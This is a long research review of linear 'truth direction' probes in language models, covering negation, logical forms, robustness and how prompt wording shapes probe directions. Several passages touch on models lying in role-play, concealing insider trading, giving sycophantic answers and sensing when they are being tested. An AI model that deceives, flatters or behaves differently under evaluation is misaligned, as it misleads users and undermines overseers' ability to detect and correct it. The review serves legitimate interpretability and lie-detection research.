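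The trained network learned a similar form of cancellation. Its vectors for a subject and the matching attribute pointed in roughly opposite directions along their main axis of variation, so their average was near zero. A probe applied before normalisation performed no better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the number of facts and the size of the activations. With 256 numbers per activation, the final AUROC at the second subject was 0.91 for 512 facts and 0.86 for 4,096. With only 32 numbers, it stayed near 0.5. At the first attribute, the AUROC did not exceed 0.62 in any of these networks, which do not need the information until the second subject. In four of five runs, a deeper network with three layers instead computed the truth of the first statement at its attribute and copied the result forward.

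### The same predictions in pretrained models

To move closer to ordinary language, the team trained transformers with up to nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts and altered versions of them. Each document paired two true sentences or two false ones. The networks again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later, and the two became almost perfectly separable in the final layers. But the team trained each network on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not test whether one direction would work for several kinds.

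Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, is also affected by nearby falsehoods. Putting two false sentences before a CounterFact sentence, instead of two true ones, made the correct ending 4.55 times less probable. At layer 11, adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that the truth direction plays some part in the effect and that the model was not only imitating the earlier wrong endings.

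The timing experiment used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Its probe had to tell whether the preceding sentences were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, both measures rose together for much of training, without the abrupt second phase seen in the small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts kept appearing in Pythia's training data. They also found no sign that normalisation created the separation, which built up gradually over many layers. The Pythia results are compatible with the hypothesis about why a truth direction forms, but they do not support this particular mechanism.

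Large models may not settle into one way of judging truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OLMo3 and Apertus models saved during training. They showed each copy some obviously true and false claims with their labels, then asked about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Over the course of training, the models repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what merely sounds true. They measured the models' answers rather than their activations, so a truth direction might have survived these switches. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a large model keeps using a notion of truth once it has acquired one.

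### Truthful and untruthful personas

The co-occurrence hypothesis simplifies an earlier explanation from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). No source on the internet is right about everything, so a model needs some way to connect sources that are right about different subjects. Joshi and colleagues propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and so form a group called a persona. The model infers from a text which persona wrote it, represents this in its activations and continues the text as that persona would.

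Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the question alone predicted better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Alpaca had not yet produced an answer, so the probe could not have detected whether the answer was true. The researchers think it probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

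Further training on truthful answers raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia lowered the share to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. But "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, and Alpaca may have learned that pattern instead. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

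To control the training data, the team also invented arithmetic operators, gave each one two meanings, and randomly chose one meaning as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. Every equation began with a speaker's name. In one version of the data, two speakers usually used the true meanings and two usually used the false ones. In the other, each speaker was right about different operators. Probes trained on half of the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better in the first version, while their results in the second varied widely.

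Just before one network completed an equation, probes recovered both the true answer (in 92% to 100% of cases) and the false one (in 79% to 96%), whether or not the speaker was truthful. The probes' accuracy on unrelated answers was at most 48%. The network seems to compute what each kind of speaker would say and then select one of the two answers, so a search for truth-like features could find either answer.

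In the arithmetic data, the speaker's name reveals whether the source is reliable before any statement appears. Ravfogel and colleagues' documents contain no such sign, so their network has to compare the statement with what it has memorised. This shows that a truth direction can form without cues from names or style. The two meanings in the arithmetic data are also symmetric. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would still leave two groups of speakers with consistent opinions, so only the experimenters' choice makes one group truthful.

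### A belief or a mark of reliable text

In Ravfogel and colleagues' documents, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. If most documents gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would memorise Sydney and treat a document that gave Canberra as unreliable. Real misconceptions are often like this, with the false claim appearing more often than the true one. In such cases the direction would still show whether a statement agrees with what the network has learned, which is close to a belief, though a mistaken one.

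The direction might instead represent whether the current document is reliable. Consider a longer document: "France, Rome, Italy, Madrid, Japan, Tokyo". The last statement matches the network's memory, but the first two are false. A feature for the network's belief should mark the last statement as true, while a feature for reliability should mark the document as doubtful. The two features would rarely differ on the four-token documents, since both statements in each document come from the same kind of source. The small network uses the direction to adjust how much its next prediction relies on memory, which fits reliability at least as well as belief. In Pythia, the probe had to classify the preceding sentences as a group, so it could have succeeded by reading either feature.

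None of these documents contains a negation. Training a model on them can help explain why true and false statements separate along a direction, but it doesn't test whether a statement and its negation fall on opposite sides of that direction, as Burns's search requires.

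## Whether labelled probes find one truth direction across negation, logic and subject

Probes for real language models first failed on negation. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. It was highly accurate, but all its training statements were affirmative. As Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) then showed that the classifier failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

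A probe's failure to generalize could come from the probe, its training examples, or the model, which might have no single representation of truth. Later studies have blamed each of these. Their results also bear on whether the direction that Burns's method searches for exists.

### Linear structure in simple statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked at activations before training any probes. They used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write sets of short, uncontroversial statements, so that the statements in a set differed little except in whether they were true. They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the directions along which the activations varied most. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, true statements separated from false ones along the top two directions.

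Truth stood out partly because little else varied between the templated statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used more varied statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and found true and false ones intermixed along the directions of greatest variation. An unlabelled method that favours salient features could therefore detect truth in templated statements but miss it in ordinary text.

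Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to study by patching, or copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They asked the model whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and asked the same about Toronto in a separate prompt. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The influential activations were at the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the very end of the prompt. The model has processed the whole statement by its last word and full stop, so the activations there may store whether it is true.

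A direction that separates true from false statements might only represent how likely the text is. Among affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the statement. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish translations. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A direction that represented likelihood would therefore have the opposite relation to truth in negated statements.

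The directions that Marks and Tegmark found sometimes reversed. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. Model size had a similar effect. Llama-2-7B grouped "larger than" and "smaller than" statements by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements of these two kinds separated in opposite directions, and in Llama-2-70B they separated in a common direction.

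Marks and Tegmark suggested that such activations represent both truth and a rival feature, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China". Truth and association agree on affirmative statements but not on negated ones, so a probe that has mixed them up misclassifies negated statements.

### Why a probe can reverse on negated statements

Bürger and colleagues express this idea as an equation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

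a ≈ μ + τg + τps

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector s is a polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

The product τp is 1 for both "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is not in Spain", since the second is both false and negated. It is −1 for both "Madrid is in Peru" and "Madrid is not in Peru". The component along s therefore indicates whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. This is close to the association feature that Marks and Tegmark had in mind.

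Suppose that μ is zero, g is (1, 0) and s is (0, 2):

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Projection onto (1, 2) | Projection onto (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Madrid is in Peru | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Madrid is not in Peru | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Madrid is not in Spain | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

One simple probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. On the affirmative statements alone, this gives (2, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 2). This probe separates Spain from Peru by a wide margin because both features contribute to the gap. But it gives the true negated statement −3 and the false one 3, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0.

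With all four statements, the averages are (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false, because the second numbers cancel. The probe's direction is now (1, 0), which scores every true statement higher than every false one. Adding only more affirmative statements would not have fixed the direction, because truth and association agree on all of them.

The same reasoning works for any g and s. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + s, and a true negated statement lies at g − s. Multiplying them gives

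(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

If s is longer than g, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. If they are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If g is longer, it scores the true ones higher, but by a smaller margin than before.

A negation consistency check would reveal the faulty probe without any labels. The probe gives positive scores to both "Madrid is in Spain" (5) and "Madrid is not in Spain" (3), although one of the two must be false. A probe along s alone also fails the check because it gives both statements the same score. A probe along g passes, with scores of 1 and −1.

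Bürger and colleagues fitted g and s to layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using labelled statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, classes of animals and the home countries of inventors. They held out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topics, g had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while s had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

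Negated statements also require a slightly different threshold from affirmative ones, so Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD, learns a further direction for whether a sentence is negated and uses it to adjust the threshold. On unseen topics, TTPD was 93.9% accurate. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6% without this adjustment, so most of the improvement comes from training on both kinds of statement.

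TTPD did better on lies in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about insects. Each of the 26 scenarios also had a version in which the model had no reason to lie. Of the 208 replies, 49 were clear lies and 55 were clearly truthful. TTPD classified 93.8% of these 104 replies correctly, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe, whose results varied much more between training runs. The accuracy figures exclude the other half of the replies, which were ambiguous or fitted neither description, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

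### Whether the model, the layer or the probe is at fault

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation and attributes the failure to the models. It trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements, one topic at a time, and tested them on the negations of statements about the same facts. One of the four was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The number of topics on which the probes transferred rose with the general capability of the model:

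| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. This supports the claim that a simple probe is enough once the model represents truth consistently.

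However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite being barely better than guessing. In the equation, success means only that g has become longer than s. The counts therefore indicate where the reversal stops, which can be long before the probe is reliable.

The study also used activations from a single layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-2-7B, this separation peaked clearly only for the Spanish translations. The zero in the table may partly reflect how weakly that model separates true from false, as well as any inconsistency between affirmative and negated statements.

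In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negations, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers transferred well.

They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of the two directions explained. At layer 7, s explained about 38% and g about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, s was fading and g explained more than s. A rough calculation, treating these shares as the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors, puts the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about 126° apart at layer 7 and 90° apart at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in Llama-2-13B,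 where the affirmative and negated directions were first opposite, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

This explains much of the disagreement. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of a very similar model, where the two directions are about equally strong, so they found a plane and needed both kinds of statement to pick out g. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also probed layer 12, in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. When g and s are this close in strength, small differences between topics could decide whether a probe reverses, which fits the finding that probes transferred on four topics out of six. Probes a few layers later might have transferred on all six. The reported link with capability could therefore partly reflect how far each model's processing had got at the chosen layer.

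Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a passing stage in the model's processing. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity. But these probes separate true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly, which they couldn't do if they detected only whether "not" was present. The early layers may instead represent whether the city and country match, and later layers may combine this with the "not".

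### "And", "or" and answers to questions

Probes trained on data that includes negations transfer fairly well to other logical forms. Bürger and colleagues tested g on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, which they had not used for training. It separated true from false in all of them, and adding "and" and "or" statements to the training set improved the separation only slightly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, though on three topics they did clearly better with "and" than with "or".

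These tests can't show that the model represents what "and" and "or" mean. Suppose a direction adds up the truth of the parts, scoring each true part as 1 and each false part as −1. A true "and" statement then scores 2, and a false one scores 0 or −2. A true "or" statement scores 0 or 2, and a false one scores −2. The AUROC is 1 within each form, even though the sum ignores the connective. A harder test would mix the forms and compare "A and B" with "A or B" when only A is true. Both score 0, but only the "or" statement is true.

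*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also tested its probes on answers to questions, again with Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the statements are much cleaner examples of truth and falsehood.

As a practical test, the study sampled 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions and kept only those that a probe rated more likely true than false. The probe kept 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% before filtering. The rejected answers were usually wrong, so the probe's ratings are informative, but these figures imply that it kept about 65% of the wrong answers along with about 93% of the correct ones.

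*Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably detect an overlap between what is true and what people widely believe. A probe's transfer from statements about cities to statements about chemistry doesn't show whether it is tracking truth or common belief.

### Statements that take several steps to check

The statements so far mostly require a model to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require it to work something out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five, and equations with one, two or three operations. True and false statements of these kinds became separable much later in the network than simple factual ones, and often less completely.

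Probes for lists of two cities had an AUROC near 1, perhaps because the model can check each city separately without counting. The score fell sharply with three cities and only a little further with four or five, so the drop seems to come from the need to count. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Some information about the longer lists was therefore present, but the direction that worked for two-city lists missed most of it.

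Probes trained on arithmetic had similar limits. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations transferred well to simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but it did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't evaluate an expression with three operations as it reads, it has no belief about the result, and even a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score near chance. Weak results on the hardest equations are therefore compatible with a general truth direction. The five-city lists are better evidence against one, because a probe trained on them found information that the simpler probe missed. But those sentences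 are longer as well as harder, and the largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:", probes for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those trained on the bare statements. Differently worded questions led to similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. But arithmetic probes trained with the question transferred better to simple facts, and the one-operation probe's score rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

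This effect required both the question and the word "Answer". The question alone hardly moved the direction, and the word "Answer" did not improve transfer when a meaningless phrase replaced the question. A plausible explanation is that the full prompt leaves the model about to produce a "yes" or "no", and the probe reads this coming output. Such a probe would transfer well between subjects, but it could not reveal a belief that differs from what the model is going to say.

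### General and specific directions in one model

Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both a general truth direction and many narrower ones. They call this the truthfulness spectrum. If they are right, a general direction may exist even when a probe fails on a new subject, because training on one subject may produce a mixture of directions that give the same answers on that subject.

They collected statements of five kinds: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. For example, probes trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The probes transferred more unevenly to earlier tests of deception, such as a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading.

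Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did poorly on two new datasets. One tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. The team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, its reply counted as a lie. Replies to an expert who already agreed with the model served as the honest examples. The probes scored about 0.55 or somewhat higher on this task, depending on how the team trained them.

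These replies may not all be lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, and a model that revises its answer after reading it may believe the new answer. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident or when its first answer was right. This pattern could equally come from deliberate flattery held back by confidence or from reasonable changes of mind. If the model changed its mind in some cases, a good probe for belief should fail to separate those replies from the honest ones.

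In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user wanted false statements, Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth again scored near 0.55 on this dataset. A probe that tracked only literal truth would get the labels backwards and score near 0, so the instruction must have changed the activations along the probes' directions. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth.

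Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, and it performed well on each. They take this as proof of a general truth direction. But true statements count as lies in the dishonest-person data, so a direction that works on both those data and ordinary facts can't represent literal truth. It might represent something like whether a reply is what the situation calls for.

More generally, a probe trained jointly on several subjects can also succeed when the model has no truth feature that they share. If a model stored truth about geography in one entry of the activation and truth about arithmetic in another, a direction that added the two would work for both subjects, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise themselves. A fairer test uses a subject left out of training. Bürger and colleagues' probe passed such a test for new topics, and Liu and colleagues (2024) found that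 training on more than 40 datasets made probes transfer much better to new tasks.

### Measuring whether two probes agree

The usual measure of similarity between two probes is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ying and colleagues found that it was near 0 for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. They proposed weighting it by how activations vary in the test data:

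cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, where w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction.

For example, suppose the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign of their weight on the second number, which varies much less than the first, so they rank most statements alike.

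Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The fit is this close because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. One of the probes was trained on examples of that kind and ranks them almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must rank them well too. The measure explains transfer after the fact, but it can't predict transfer to questions nobody can label, because computing it requires a good probe for those questions.

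Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine to compare probes trained with and without instructions, but probes whose directions are nearly perpendicular by that measure might still classify most statements the same way. Their transfer results are stronger evidence than the cosines that instructions matter.

### How many directions there are

To isolate directions of different breadth, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe on all their domains, each time removing its direction from the activations before training the next. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, were accurate across the domains. After removing further directions shared by smaller groups of domains, the team trained probes on one domain at a time. These remained highly accurate on their own domain but fell to near chance on almost all others. In a separate experiment, the team erased the information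 that predicts one kind of truth and retrained the probes. Each new probe still transferred to some domains and failed on others, which suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not by all.

This seems to conflict with Bürger and colleagues' finding of two directions. They averaged the model's representations of the true and the false statements in each dataset and found that two principal components explained just over 60% of the remaining variation. No prominent third component appeared, even after they added statements containing "and" or "or" and statements in German. But the averages came from only six topics of short factual statements, and nearly 40% of the variation lay outside the plane formed by the two components. When they removed that plane, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, using a direction that did not work for other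 topics, which makes it a specific direction in Ying and colleagues' sense. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

The specific directions also had more useful effects on behaviour. Using 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues compared the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, while steering along a general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and using only factual questions favours directions learned from facts. Still, they weaken the case that the model uses the general direction, as it should if that direction represents a belief.

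Later training can rearrange these directions. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, detected sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.74 in base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe that works on a base model may therefore generalize less well after developers turn that model into an assistant.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

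All of these probes sort statements into two groups, but a model may have no basis for choosing either. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) define a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither true nor false otherwise.

To create such cases, they used invented names in statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A two-way probe has to label the statement about Staakess true or false, and it can do so with high confidence. They also object that most probes read only the last token, although the relevant information may appear at another token and may not reach the last one unchanged.

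Their alternative, sAwMIL, uses every token in a statement and learns which ones carry the signal. It trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", then combines them into three probabilities. A final calibration step lets it return more than one label when the evidence is unclear, so that the returned labels include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models and report that truth and falsehood are not represented symmetrically, and that the models have a third signal for "neither". Some common probes transferred unreliably and occasionally did worse than simply asking the model.

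Different directions for "true" and "false" would not by themselves prove the asymmetry. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" ones at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood mirror each other. The direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −0.5), and for the false statements it is (−1.5, −0.5). These aren't opposites, because each probe must also separate its group from the "neither" statements.

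The third category doesn't always conflict with negation consistency either. A statement with a probability of 0.6 and its negation with 0.4 may both fall below the threshold for belief, yet their probabilities add up to one. The conflict arises when the model has little support for either, say 0.05 for each. A negation-consistent probe would have to raise these to something like 0.5 each, the same values it should give "This coin will land heads" and its negation. Its output then can't distinguish a question the model can interpret but not answer from one about a city that doesn't exist.

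A probe for "neither" might detect only that a name is unfamiliar. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separates unfamiliarity from "neither" by comparing statements about invented names, such as Staakess, with statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Neither kind of statement is true of the real world, but a model's training data probably contains a lot about Bikini Bottom and nothing about Staakess.

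They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones and from those that are neither, then relabelled one group of the "neither" statements as true and retrained it. The retraction rate is the share of real true statements first classified as true that the probe no longer classified as true after retraining. If a probe classifies 200 true statements as true at first and only 150 of those after retraining, the rate is 25%. In a parallel experiment, they placed 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asked the model itself whether a real statement was true, false or neither.

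Across 21 models, the invented statements generally caused more retractions than the fictional ones, especially when the team questioned the models directly, where the retraction rate often exceeded 50%. The two experiments measure different things. Retraining a probe does not change the model's activations, so a retraction there means the boundary between the groups has moved. In direct questioning, a hundred invented statements in the prompt can lead the model itself to reject a fact it had accepted, but it may only be treating the whole list as nonsense.

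## Whether labelled probes survive a change of wording, speaker or conversation

Whether Madrid is in Spain doesn't depend on who says so, how they spell it or what they were discussing beforehand. A probe that reads a model's belief about Madrid should therefore give the same result in every setting, unless the setting changes the belief. Some findings suggest that settings matter. Poulis and colleagues changed a probe's direction by adding a question to the prompt, and Burns and colleagues made one model's answers worse by putting wrong answers before the question.

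A new setting can change a probe's direction or its verdict on a particular statement. These invented activations show the difference:

| Statement | Ordinary prompt | After a chat about crystals | With a new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Madrid is in Peru | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Crystals do not cure flu | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) |
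| Crystals cure flu | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |

With the ordinary prompt, a probe along (1, 0) scores both true statements 2 and both false ones −2. After the chat, it still separates the statements about Madrid, but it scores the false statement about crystals higher than the true one, so the verdict on crystals has reversed while the direction has stayed the same. With the new instruction, all four projections onto (1, 0) are 0, so the old probe fails. A new probe along (0, 1) would separate the statements correctly, so only the direction has changed.

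Researchers can apply the old probe in the new setting or train a new one there. A new probe can find a direction that has moved, but it can also hide a reversal. A probe trained only on the crystal statements after the chat would learn (−1, 0) and classify both correctly.

### Typos, translations and unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on altered text. They wanted to know whether true and false statements remain separable at all when the text looks less like a model's training data. Their material was Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements and three sets of questions (MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA), with each question joined to a right or wrong answer. They altered it in five ways:

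- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- the word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character ("In Spain, Madrid is")
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, which also reverses the correct label.

They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families with three methods. Two were probes on the activations, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and compares its probabilities for the two possible replies.

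To measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model, the team used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens and P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to token uᵢ. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the first probability to 1/128, the perplexity rises to 32. OLMo's training data is public, so the team could check this measure there. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

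On the unaltered simple statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC fell for all three as perplexity rose, and the same happened for most of the other models and datasets. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a straight line, which for Llama on the simple statements was about −0.45 for both probes and −0.64 for P(True).

These slopes are hard to interpret. The team calls them standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, and the published value for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is −5.30. This is the largest model, and it generally had the steepest slopes for the two probes. If the slope measures how much AUROC falls per unit of perplexity, its steepness may be weak evidence about robustness. Most text is more predictable to a large model, so the same fall in AUROC occurs over a smaller range of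 perplexity and gives a steeper slope.

The decline also affected facts the model seemed to know. On the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered correctly in their original form, AUROC started higher but fell at least as steeply. P(True) fell too, so the model was apparently worse at judging the altered statements, and in such cases it may have no clear belief for a probe to find. Some edits may also have removed the fact from the statement, since a short name can be unrecognisable after several typos. Another possible cause is that the team chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, so a separation that had moved to another layer would have counted as a loss.

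Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the drop in AUROC. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than other changes did, although Bürger and colleagues had found that their truth direction worked on German translations. Errors by the translation software may have caused part of this drop. Familiar subjects were also not consistently more robust. Questions on US history had an average perplexity of 6.3 and lost separability quickly, while questions on electrical engineering averaged 19.3 and lost little. But the engineering questions started with an AUROC of only 0.64, which left them less room to fall, and the history questions were much longer.

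Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUROC. Haller and colleagues conclude that the trained probes caused the earlier failures on negated statements, since the model's representations still separated true from false. Their results support separability but don't show that affirmative and negated statements share a direction. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, a new probe trained on negated statements learns g − s, which separates true from false even where the old direction, g + s, ranks false statements above true ones.

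### How much of a direction comes from the prompt

Comparing probe directions shows how much they depend on the prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, compared directions for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model's activations indicate that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for such a direction by subtracting the average activation for prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. The method does not specify how to word either kind of prompt.

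Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use. Each pairing of a test framing with an ordinary-use framing gave one direction, for a total of 36 per model. The task inside the framings was exactly the same text each time, so only the framings could make the directions differ. The comparison covered ten small open models, ranging from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

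When Noël used the same pair of framings on two separate halves of the tasks, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. More examples would not have closed this gap, because a single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the one from the full set. Finding the same direction in both halves of the examples therefore shows only that the direction doesn't depend on which examples were used.

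To find where the differences come from, the direction for test framing i and ordinary framing j can be written as a sum:

dᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here m is the average of all 36 directions. The vector aᵢ is what the six directions with test framing i have in common beyond m, and bⱼ is the same for ordinary framing j. The remainder, rᵢⱼ, is specific to the combination of i and j. On average, the squared lengths of the four parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so each part accounts for a share of the total, which Noël calls the direction variance. The common part m accounted for 27.3%, the test framing for 39.9% and the ordinary framing for 31.5%, which leaves about 1% for the remainder.

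These shares explain the average cosine. Any pair of framings has the same test framing as 5 of the other 35 pairs, and the same ordinary framing as another 5. If all the directions are about equally long, the expected cosine between two different pairs is

0.273 + (5/35) × 0.399 + (5/35) × 0.315 = 0.375

which matches the measured value. For two pairs with no framing in common, only the first term remains. Two research groups that each wrote their own prompts should therefore expect a cosine of about 0.27, or an angle of 74°.

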